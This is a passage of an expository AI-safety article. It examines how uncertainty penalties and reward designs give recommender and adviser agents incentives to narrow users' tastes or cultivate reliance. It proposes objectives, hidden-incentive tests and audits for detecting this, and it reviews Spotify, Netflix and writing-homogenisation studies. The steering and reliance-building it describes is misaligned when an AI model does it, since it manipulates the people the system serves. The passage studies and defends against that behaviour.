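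The baseline's starting time also matters. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the designer restarts the baseline after each action, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning. For Maya, a baseline that restarts every week would treat last week's narrowing as natural. Path-specific objectives have this weakness because they take her present tastes as the starting point for each decision.

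Using the first day as the baseline can cause the opposite problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists *offsetting* among the bad incentives that a poor baseline can create. An agent that offsets cancels the effects of its own useful work to return to the baseline. If a good recommendation leads Maya to love opera, an agent penalized for departures from an opera-free baseline can reduce its penalty by leading her away from opera again. The same paper warns that with a do-nothing baseline, the agent is not penalized for any harm that would happen if it did nothing.

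There may be no objective that fully escapes this trade-off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each may either permit undesirable influence or avoid so much risk that it is impractical.

### Comparing uncertainty within the same state

When the uncertainty penalty is the only source of the incentive, the designer can change the penalty and avoid having to predict what Maya would have become. One possible version, which is an illustration and not an established method, is

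λ·[ u(s,a) − min over a′ of u(s,a′) ].

This penalizes a video only for its uncertainty above that of the least uncertain video available in the same state. Suppose Maya's varied habits add 0.4 to the uncertainty of every video. The subtraction cancels that 0.4 whether it comes from her moods or from missing data, so the designer doesn't have to separate the two. An untested video with an uncertainty of 0.9 still gets a penalty of (0.9 − 0.5)λ = 0.4λ if a well-tested one at 0.5 is available.

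If the agent's usual recommendations are also the best-known ones in each state, the penalty in the constructed example disappears, so serving Maya returns 10 and nudging her returns 8.9. But the relative penalty doesn't remove incentives that come from the reward itself. If typical habits earned a reward of 1.2 per step, nudging would return 11.6 and the agent would nudge her.

It can also fail when the best video for Maya isn't the best-known one. Suppose that, while her habits are varied, the catalogue includes a dull but well-tested video with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5. The usual recommendation then has an excess of 0.4 and is worth 0.6 per step, so the return from serving her is 6. The return from nudging her is 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 if the usual recommendation for typical habits has no excess. The agent again gains by moving her to a state where the recommendation it favours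 is also the best-known one.

A more serious weakness is that a relative penalty does little when the agent understands every action poorly. If the platform had shown every video only five times, all of them would have about the same uncertainty and none would be penalized much. The agent would pick whichever had been luckiest, as it would without any pessimism. The same problem arises in a hospital when a patient has a rare disease and every treatment is uncertain. A designer who uses a relative penalty therefore needs a separate rule for cases where even the best-understood action is too uncertain, and the natural rule is for the agent to ask someone.

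### Asking instead of guessing

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans pessimistically and sometimes defers to a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent takes its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case return across them. To decide when to defer, it randomly samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the mentor's return. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero.

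Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event. For any such event, the agent can consider a world model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Past experience can't contradict that model, because the event has never happened. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

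The probability of breaking precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial belief in that gloomy model. If w is 0.01, a β of 0.999 limits the probability to 10% and a β of 0.9999 limits it to 1%. This limit applies even if the designer can't describe the event in advance, as long as the agent's history of actions and observations determines whether it has happened and working this out is not too complex.

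This would protect Maya against new kinds of influence better than familiar ones. If the old recommender had already narrowed the tastes of thousands of viewers, and the agent's history included them, narrowing one more viewer's tastes would not be unprecedented. The agent also doesn't preserve its mentor's variety. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Similarly, if an editor deliberately varied Maya's recommendations, the agent could end up favoring the most profitable genre. Computing the agent's policy is also feasible only for very simple sets of models.

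*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more explicit rule for when to ask. The agent asks its mentor for help unless the mentor has already taken the action it is considering in a sufficiently similar state. This assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. Both the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even when mistakes are irreversible.

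The growth is only slightly slower when states are complicated. For states described by n numbers, both limits grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this allows questions on about 3% of steps when n = 1 and on about 53% when n = 10. A useful description of Maya would need many more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably. Their rule also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which current methods for detecting unfamiliar states can't do.

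An agent can also ask too often. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that asks whenever its confidence drops is no longer autonomous. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard rule, under which the agent defers to an expert only if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. High uncertainty isn't enough, because the expert may be just as uncertain, as when an editor can't predict Maya's Friday mood any better than the program can.

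The same paper distinguishes deferring from asking for clarification, in which the agent keeps control and requests information. Clarification can resolve aleatoric uncertainty, which more logs can't. By asking Maya one question on Friday evening, the agent can learn what it couldn't from five years of Friday logs.

Asking Maya still leaves the agent some incentive to change her if each question lowers its return. Suppose a wrong guess about her Friday choice lowers the return by 1 and a question lowers it by 0.1. If the agent can't ask, it loses 0.5 per Friday on average with broad Maya and 0.05 with narrow Maya, so it gains 0.45 by narrowing her. If it can ask, it loses 0.1 with broad Maya and still loses 0.05 with narrow Maya, because it just guesses her choice. It then gains only 0.05 by narrowing her. The designer can remove this remaining incentive by fixing the rule for asking in advance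 and leaving the penalty for questions out of the return that the agent maximises.

Questions give the agent another way to influence people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an adviser whose users give more approval to the same answer once they have come to rely on it. The adviser therefore gains by cultivating reliance, and a more patient adviser builds more influence before it stops, reaching a level of 1/3 when the discount factor is 0.6 and 8/9 when it is 0.9. Resetting the relationship often enough removes this incentive, but capping the adviser's influence doesn't if the cap leaves room for reliance to grow. A recommender that asks Maya what she wants should therefore not earn a reward for her agreement, or it may gain by teaching her to say yes.

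### Combining the repairs

The table shows the returns in the constructed example at λ = 1, first with the original reward of 0.9 per step for typical habits and then with 1.2. The return from serving Maya is the same in both cases.

| Objective | Serve | Nudge (0.9) | Nudge (1.2) | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 5 | 7.5 | 10.2 | An uncertainty score |
| Path-specific | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | A forecast of her habits under a default |
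| Charge of 0.4 per changed step | 5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | The same forecast, and a weight |
| Relative penalty | 10 | 8.9 | 11.6 | Comparable scores for all available actions |
| Relative and path-specific | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 | The forecast and the comparable scores |

If the incentive disappears when the designer sets λ to zero, the relative penalty is the easiest repair to try, because it requires no forecast of how Maya would have developed. If the incentive remains, changing her increases the reward itself, and the designer needs a path-specific objective or a penalty on the change. Combining the relative penalty with a path-specific objective prevents the nudge under either reward and avoids penalising the agent for Maya's ordinary unpredictability. A rule for when to ask can then cover the states in which even the best-understood action is too uncertain.

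This combination still allows the drift that Farquhar and colleagues saw under a random recommender. A penalty for departures from a natural course would discourage some of that drift, but the designer should first apply the interference test to the penalty. If the penalty by itself rewards the agent for keeping Maya away from opera, it replaces one form of narrowing with another.

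## Testing whether an agent is cautious or is narrowing people

An agent can learn to change people even when its objective looks safe, because what it learns also depends on how the designer trains it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, as when a recommender alters its viewers' tastes.

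In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the agent's performance. Training *reveals* the incentive if an agent with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour, and *hides* it otherwise. The tests are simple enough that an agent almost certainly acts on any incentive its training reveals.

### Two unit tests

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its score drops by the square of each error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number stops varying in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 lowers the score by an extra 0.25 or so per round, on average. If the other number's variance is 1, this prediction also avoids an average loss of 1 in the next round. A program fails the test if it shifts its prediction to stop the other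 number from varying.

In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and 1 less in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to put its surroundings into a state that earns more reward later, as Maya's recommender does when it nudges her.

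### Training choices that revealed the incentive

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Many agents failed once the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures. A large population is more likely to include an agent that happens to cooperate and does unusually well, and replacement then copies that agent.

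Selection over a longer period was only one cause of cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Because of this correlation, Q-learning learned mostly to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, even with no population and no weight on future rewards. Those runs needed a specially chosen starting point, and Q-learning always defected without it. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent with a one-step horizon will ignore its effect on people. An operator who tries several recommenders each month and keeps the most accurate is doing a slow version of population-based training, even if each recommender plans only one step ahead.

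The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's changes goes to another learner. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also built the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Over 20 runs with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made accuracy rise faster and users' interests change faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests more only when accuracy was above about 60%, so a weak agent might pass a test that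 a stronger version would fail.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end, so a shorter experiment would have made the remedy look successful. Swapping delayed learning and then improved accuracy, and accurate recommendations cause more drift in this simulation.

### A factorial test

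Krueger and colleagues kept the objective fixed and varied the training. To find out whether an uncertainty penalty causes steering, a designer has to keep the training fixed and vary the penalty, along with the conditions that could make the penalty matter. A factorial test does this by trying every combination of conditions. The design below is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it in full. It has four factors:

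- little or much data on atypical people
- low or high natural variation in their choices
- influence on them possible or blocked
- λ at zero and at several higher values, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2

The amount of data and the variation in behavior need to be separate factors because an atypical person can be very regular. A viewer who watches a silent film every night is rare in the logs but easy to predict once the model has enough data on her. With five values of λ there are 40 combinations, so 20 random seeds for each would take 800 training runs, which is feasible with a small simulator.

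1. Write the simulated people as an explicit program, with known choice probabilities and a known rule for how repeated recommendations change them. Setting the strength of that rule to zero blocks influence.
2. Generate logs for each condition. When influence is possible, include the same number of viewers whose tastes narrowed in every log. Otherwise, the larger datasets might also teach the agent more about how to narrow people's tastes.
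3. Train a new world model and agent for each condition. An agent that trains with influence blocked can then learn that nudging doesn't work.
4. Run each agent on new simulated people, then remove it and keep recording their choices. Do the same with a program that recommends at random, because tastes may drift under any recommender.
5. Take the agents that trained with influence blocked and run them on people whom they can influence. Training gave these agents no reason to steer, so any extra narrowing they cause is a side effect.

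Suppose a measure of people's variety falls by 0.05 under random recommendations, by 0.15 under an agent trained with influence blocked, and by 0.40 under an agent trained with influence possible. Then about 0.25 of the loss comes from the incentive to steer, 0.10 is a side effect of the agent's recommendations, and 0.05 would have happened anyway.

The constructed example from earlier sections gives specific predictions. Maya's varied habits had an uncertainty of 0.3 from lack of data and 0.2 from natural variation, and typical habits had 0.05 of each. Suppose "much data" divides the lack-of-data part by ten, and "low variation" reduces Maya's natural variation to 0.05. The table shows the λ above which the agent does better by nudging her.

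| Source of the incentive | Little data, high variation | Much data, high variation | Little data, low variation | Much data, low variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on lack of data | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.49 | 4.89 |
| Penalty on natural variation | 0.81 | 0.81 | Never | Never |
| Penalty on both | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 4.89 |
| Task reward (1.2 per step for typical habits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With influence blocked, nudging never pays.

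At λ = 1, each possible cause of steering produces a different pattern. A penalty on lack of data causes steering when data are scarce, and the steering fades as data grow. A penalty on natural variation causes steering whenever variation is high, however much data the agent has. A penalty on both causes steering unless data are plentiful and variation is low. If the task reward is the cause, the agent steers in every condition, even at λ = 0.

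LILI, a method from Xie and colleagues that uses only task reward, shows what steering can look like at λ = 0. In one simulation, the agent had to stay close to a hidden target that moved in response to it. The agent deliberately overshot and undershot the target to keep it near the agent's starting point.

Real results would be less tidy than the table because the scatter a model predicts includes some of the model's own error, so even a penalty on natural variation would shrink at first as data grew. Testing three or four amounts of data instead of two would show whether steering keeps falling or levels off. The test also needs an agent rewarded directly for narrowing people. If that agent can't learn to do it, the absence of steering in other agents is weak evidence of safety.

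### Giving the agent an accurate model, or a question

Two further arms would help identify what the agent gains from steering. These are also proposed, although Wang and colleagues did include an agent that knew its partner's true strategy.

In one arm, the designer replaces the learned model with the simulator's own rules. If steering stops, the agent was making up for its ignorance. The designer should still compute u from the accurate model, using the original formula, because setting u to zero would also remove any penalty on natural variation, and the test would then miss steering caused by that penalty.

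In the other arm, the agent can ask Maya a question for 0.2, the price of the nudge, and hears her answer before it recommends anything. It can ask once about her general tastes, which removes its lack of data, or ask every time what she wants tonight, which removes all its uncertainty for that night. The returns at λ = 1 are:

| Penalty covers | Serve | Nudge | Ask once about tastes | Ask every time |
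|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of data only | 7 | 8.15 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Natural variation only | 8 | 8.25 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8 |

If the penalty covers only natural variation, the agent still nudges. One nudge makes Maya regular for nine steps, while asking her about tonight helps for only one. An agent that nudges when asking would take the same effort is therefore gaining something from her regularity that information alone doesn't provide.

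This comparison works only if the agent is free to choose. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a language model check at every step whether it is unsure about a relevant preference and, if so, ask the user before doing anything else. Testing an agent with this prompt would be a useful extra comparison because it shows how well an agent can do when it always asks if unsure, but it can't show whether the agent would rather nudge the user than ask.

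### Measuring how varied people are

The entropy of one person's choices measures within-person variety:

H = −Σ p·log p,

where p is the share of choices that go to each genre. To measure variety between people, pool everyone's choices, calculate the entropy of the pool, and subtract the average entropy of the individuals. The result is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is zero when everyone has the same habits.

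Suppose the platform has two viewers, Maya and Tom, who both start by choosing comedies and thrillers equally often.

| | Maya's thrillers | Tom's thrillers | Within-person entropy | Spread between people | Entropy of all choices | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Both narrow to thrillers | 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 95% |
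| Each narrows to a different genre | 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 95% |

In the last case, the platform shows as many comedies and thrillers in total as before, so an operator who checks only the totals would find no change. The differences between people's viewing have even increased. But Maya and Tom have each lost most of the variety in what they watch.

The number of choices also affects the result. A viewer who splits her choices evenly between two genres has a true entropy of 0.69, but five of her choices give an average estimate of only 0.58. An auditor should therefore compare the same number of choices before and after. Entropy ignores order, so strict alternation between the two genres would still score 0.69. Calculating the entropy of each choice given the previous one would reveal the pattern.

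A platform can also become less varied because unusual people leave. Krueger and colleagues measured changes in the audience separately from changes in the interests of each type of user. The factorial test should do the same and keep recording the choices of people who stop using the agent.

The last measure is how much of the change remains after the agent leaves. Offer Maya the whole catalogue in random order and calculate

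share remaining = (H before − H now) / (H before − H when the agent left).

If she chose thrillers 95% of the time when the agent left and 80% of the time four weeks later, the entropy of her choices rose from 0.20 to 0.50. The share of the narrowing that remains is 0.19/0.49, or about 39%. A quick recovery suggests the agent mostly changed her options, while a slow one suggests it changed her tastes. The "before" value should come from similar people who never interacted with the agent, since tastes also change on their own.

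### How accuracy can rise while variety falls

Suppose a model correctly predicts 50% of choices for broad viewers and 95% for narrow ones. If 60% of viewers are broad, its overall accuracy is 68%. If the agent then narrows viewers until only 20% are broad, overall accuracy rises to 86%, although the model is no better at predicting either group. Even if the model became worse at both, with accuracies of 45% and 93%, the overall figure would still rise to 83%, whereas on the original mixture of viewers it would fall to 64%.

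*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) applies to language models a distinction like the one Hardt and colleagues drew between learning and steering. A *common-distribution* comparison tests two models on the same requests, while an *induced-distribution* comparison tests each model on the requests its own users go on to make. A fixed benchmark estimates the first quantity, and a live experiment that randomly assigns users to models estimates the second. The two quantities differ because users change what they ask for, and a larger experiment doesn't remove the difference.

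In Li's example, two models draft emails, and both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. The better model writes more excellent drafts, so its users try harder requests. The better model is at least as good as the other on both kinds of request, but its overall success rate is about 81%, against 87% for the other. Similarly, a recommender that encouraged Maya to explore opera could lose a live test to one that kept her on thrillers.

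An auditor should keep a fixed set of choices people made before the agent arrived, and measure how accurately the agent predicts both those choices and the choices of current users. If accuracy rises only for current users, the people or the mix of people has changed. The check can miss an agent that learns and steers at the same time, because accuracy could then rise on both.

Li also shows that longer sessions can make results less certain. In a simplified model, if users and the system respond strongly enough to each other, small early differences grow and the variance of the estimate increases with every exchange. Simulating many people is therefore safer than following a few for a long time.

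### How far simulated users differ from real ones

An explicit program can show whether a penalty causes steering, but its rules for how people change are the designer's guesses. Many researchers instead use language models to play the users. This is more flexible, but recent comparisons show that the simulated users are often too easy to deal with and too similar to one another.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) tested one agent with different users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

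| User | Success rate | Difference from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% | |
| Three leading models, off the shelf | 82.4–84.4% | 19 to 21 points higher |
| Two small Qwen3.5 models without simulator training | about 48–49% | 15 to 16 points lower |
| Models trained to simulate users | | At most 10.3 points either way |

Training a simulator clearly helps, but an error of up to 10 points could still hide a modest effect of λ.

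MIMESIS is a pair of models that Phan and colleagues trained on human conversations and on people's own reports of what they were thinking. They also rewarded the models for 13 realistic behaviours, such as withholding a criterion or failing to answer a question. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated users with records of real ones, the larger model scored 94.0 for fidelity, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. Most of the other models could play a described character almost perfectly. The gaps were larger in how the simulated users gave out information (91.3 against 69.5) and in pacing (91.2 against 72.5).

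This matters most for the arm in which the agent can ask a question. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users volunteer all the relevant information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never show real frustration. Asking such a user would work better than asking Maya, so the test would overestimate how far questions can replace nudges. But the error can also go the other way. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that its agents could do better with real people than with simulated users, because the people offered helpful guidance.

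Low variety is a more basic problem, since a test can't detect narrowing in people whose choices are already narrow. If simulated Maya chooses thrillers 95% of the time from the start, the entropy of her choices can fall by at most 0.20.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with real users in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. They had a language model describe each user's behaviour, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across them. On coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.028 between two groups of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best simulator. The gap was generally wider on writing.

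Mehri and colleagues also used two one-way measures. *Forward* divergence is high when simulators leave out things real users do, and *backward* divergence is high when simulators do things real users rarely do. Forward divergence matters more for detecting narrowing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the simulators closest to real users on coding, failed to reproduce terse and bossy users and added overly grateful ones.

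A simulator can also match people's average behavior while misrepresenting how much they vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a task in which a model chose the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

Asking a model to play many different characters may not fix this. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) found that simulators given characters from a large collection still behaved much alike. Basing the differences between characters on real conversations brought the simulated users much closer to real ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes the sameness to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and recommends using models without that training. Mehri and colleagues' preliminary test of one small model supports this, since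 the version without assistant training was closer to real users on writing.

Designers can also combine simulators. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by nearly 9 points, so a result from a single simulator is unreliable. The simulators should differ in behaviour. Mehri and colleagues found that many of theirs were very similar. Mixing their two best simulators reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226, but mixing two similar ones didn't help.

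### Simulated people who become someone else

Simulating users with a language model creates another problem for a factorial test. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that two simulated users with the same description can become different people when they interact with different agents. The model uses the conversation to fill in whatever the description leaves out. If a program keeps offering thrillers to simulated Maya, the model may start to simulate someone who has always loved thrillers. The results would look like steering, but the two arms would contain different people.

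To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask about things the agent can't have changed, such as the user's race or citizenship. Suppose 30% of simulated Mayas say they grew up reading crime novels after getting mostly thriller recommendations, and 10% say so after getting varied ones. This month's recommendations can't have changed anyone's childhood, so the 20-point difference shows that the simulated population has shifted, though small samples will produce some difference by chance.

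Lin and colleagues ran this check on agents that praised or criticised a book or film, and found shifts in most of the models they tested. Adding the same details to the description in both arms often reduced the shift. Details related to the task reduced it most, while general ones such as income and education sometimes increased it.

A simulator with explicit rules avoids this problem because its people can't acquire a new past. A designer could use one to identify the cause of steering, then repeat the most informative conditions with several language-model users. Only measurements of real users can show how strongly their tastes respond to months of recommendations.

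### A current reward to test

Qian and colleagues' UserRL is a convenient starting point because it provides open training environments with simulated users. In one environment, the agent has to find out a traveller's preferences, and in another it has to change the user's attitude. An agent that does well in the second should count as steering on any useful measure.

The reward in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (August 2026) would be a good candidate for the full test. Zhao, Wen and colleagues train customer-service agents partly on how the simulated user reacts next. The agent gets +1 if the user confirms something or supplies requested information, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind. Adding this reward raised average task success from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one.

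An agent can earn this reward by understanding people sooner, or by making it harder for them to change their minds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent, and cap the reward's weight at 0.5 so that task success matters more. A designer could vary that weight from 0 to 0.5 and give some simulated travellers a good reason to switch flights halfway through. If 30% of travellers have such a reason but only 10% switch when using the trained agent, the agent is probably discouraging changes that would have helped them.

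## Looking for the effect among real users

Simulated users change only in the ways that a designer or a language model has specified, so they can't show how much deployed systems narrow people's behavior. The best evidence on that comes from large experiments on streaming platforms and smaller ones on people who write with language models. None was designed to test an uncertainty penalty.

### The Spotify podcast experiment

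*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week trial that Spotify ran in April 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music history and demographic details.

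The personalised shelf increased podcast listening by 28.9%. But among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of their categories was 11.5% lower than in the control group. Listeners also differed 6.0% more from one another on the study's measure of spread. This resembles the earlier example, where Maya and Tom each narrowed to a different genre.

The personalised shelf also attracted people who wouldn't otherwise have listened, so the two groups of listeners weren't directly comparable. To correct for this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf. Entropy fell by 0.070 for them, almost the same as the uncorrected difference of 0.071. The correction assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between listeners.

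The entropy measure is crude, because Spotify divides each play equally among a podcast's category tags. Someone who plays only one show has an entropy of 1.39 if the show has four tags and zero if it has one. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference arose because the treatment group played shows with fewer tags.

The trial gave little evidence that the listeners themselves changed. Entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts that people played from the home screen, but only 3.3% lower for those they found elsewhere in the app. After the trial, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared. This convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Spotify removed the shelf and later gave everyone the personalised version. Spotify had also fixed the recommendations before the trial began, so the algorithm couldn't learn from listeners'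 responses or adapt its influence to them.

### Recommendations that broaden what people watch

An experiment at Netflix suggests the opposite. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the trial.

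Subscribers with the improved recommender played 1.2% more distinct titles, although their total plays rose by only 0.62%. Viewing also became less concentrated on hits. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which fell by 1.2%. The index is the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays, so it is 0.5 for two equally popular titles and 0.1 for ten.

Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to match people with less popular ones. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it can recommend more of the catalogue. Gao and colleagues found that pessimism, which penalises items the model knows little about, had the opposite effect and pushed their recommender towards items with plenty of data. Improving the model can therefore reduce the narrowing that such a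 penalty would otherwise cause.

All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project. The trial compared two recommenders, so it doesn't show what people would watch without one. It also counted titles rather than genres. If Maya replaced repeated viewings of one hit thriller with five obscure thrillers, she would watch more titles without broadening her taste.

The Spotify and Netflix results agree by that kind of measure. Spotify's personalised shelf also spread listening over more shows, reducing the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.692 to 0.642. Its listeners played a narrower range of categories, but the Netflix study didn't measure this.

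Results from other field experiments differ even on individual variety. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left individual variety unchanged or increased it, while reducing variety across all customers. They also cite a study of a news site where personalisation narrowed individual reading, including in sections that weren't personalised. In simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), individual variety rose sharply with recommender use on music data but changed only mildly on Amazon data. An operator therefore can't assume another platform's result applies to its own users.

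### Texts that become more alike

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people writing or generating ideas with AI to people working alone. The AI-assisted work was more alike, by an average of 0.334 standard deviations according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a random piece of assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a random piece of unassisted work about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger when people proposed ideas for a specific problem than in open-ended tasks.

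A language model can make texts more alike without changing how anyone thinks. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students made small, varied changes to their drafts after feedback from an expert. Three language models revised the same drafts with the same feedback, and they made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked for minimal edits.

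In another part of the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a language model. Heavy users wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side. However, participants decided how much to use the model, and 28 of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it. People without a firm opinion may simply have relied on it more.

How people prompt the model also matters. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that changing the prompt could make essays more diverse, even with the same model.

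### Why public text is poor evidence about people

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that variation in the complexity of online writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. But *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) warns that such changes may partly reflect AI-generated text in the data. A forum's posts can become more uniform because a chatbot wrote some of them, even if the members' own writing hasn't changed.

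The measurements can also mislead. Many studies turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and calculate the average similarity between embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu that used this method and found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments from 150 words to ten, average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the effect in the earlier study.

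Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real trend in content. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. Once they controlled for length, they found no convergence after ChatGPT in either group. An apparent convergence among answers on technical Stack Exchange sites disappeared in the same way.

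This criticism doesn't undermine the whole field. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an influential experiment in which writers who saw one AI idea produced stories that were more alike by 0.56 standard deviations. Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories with three embedding models and found effects between 0.29 and 0.50. Random assignment to conditions makes this experiment much more convincing than a trend on a website.

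Which feature of the text becomes uniform also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code from Kaggle data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in its wording, and more programmers used 42, a joke from a comic novel, as the starting number for random processes. Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems became more alike. A model could therefore get better at predicting people's code even if their approaches stayed as varied as before.

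### Whether the change lasts

The most direct evidence of a lasting change comes from a small experiment. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave 61 students creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. On the first day, everyone worked alone. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT while the others continued without it. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30.

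| | Similarity without ChatGPT | Similarity after using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before anyone used it | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students who had used ChatGPT were no longer more creative than the others, but their ideas remained more alike. The groups started out nearly equal, so existing differences are unlikely to explain this. But the day-30 result comes from a single task, listing uses for a sponge, and similarity scores can also reflect how much people write. The students may also have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT gave, which would be a narrower change than a general loss of variety.

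De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence in their meta-analysis. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that few studies contributed to that part of the analysis, so its conclusions are tentative.

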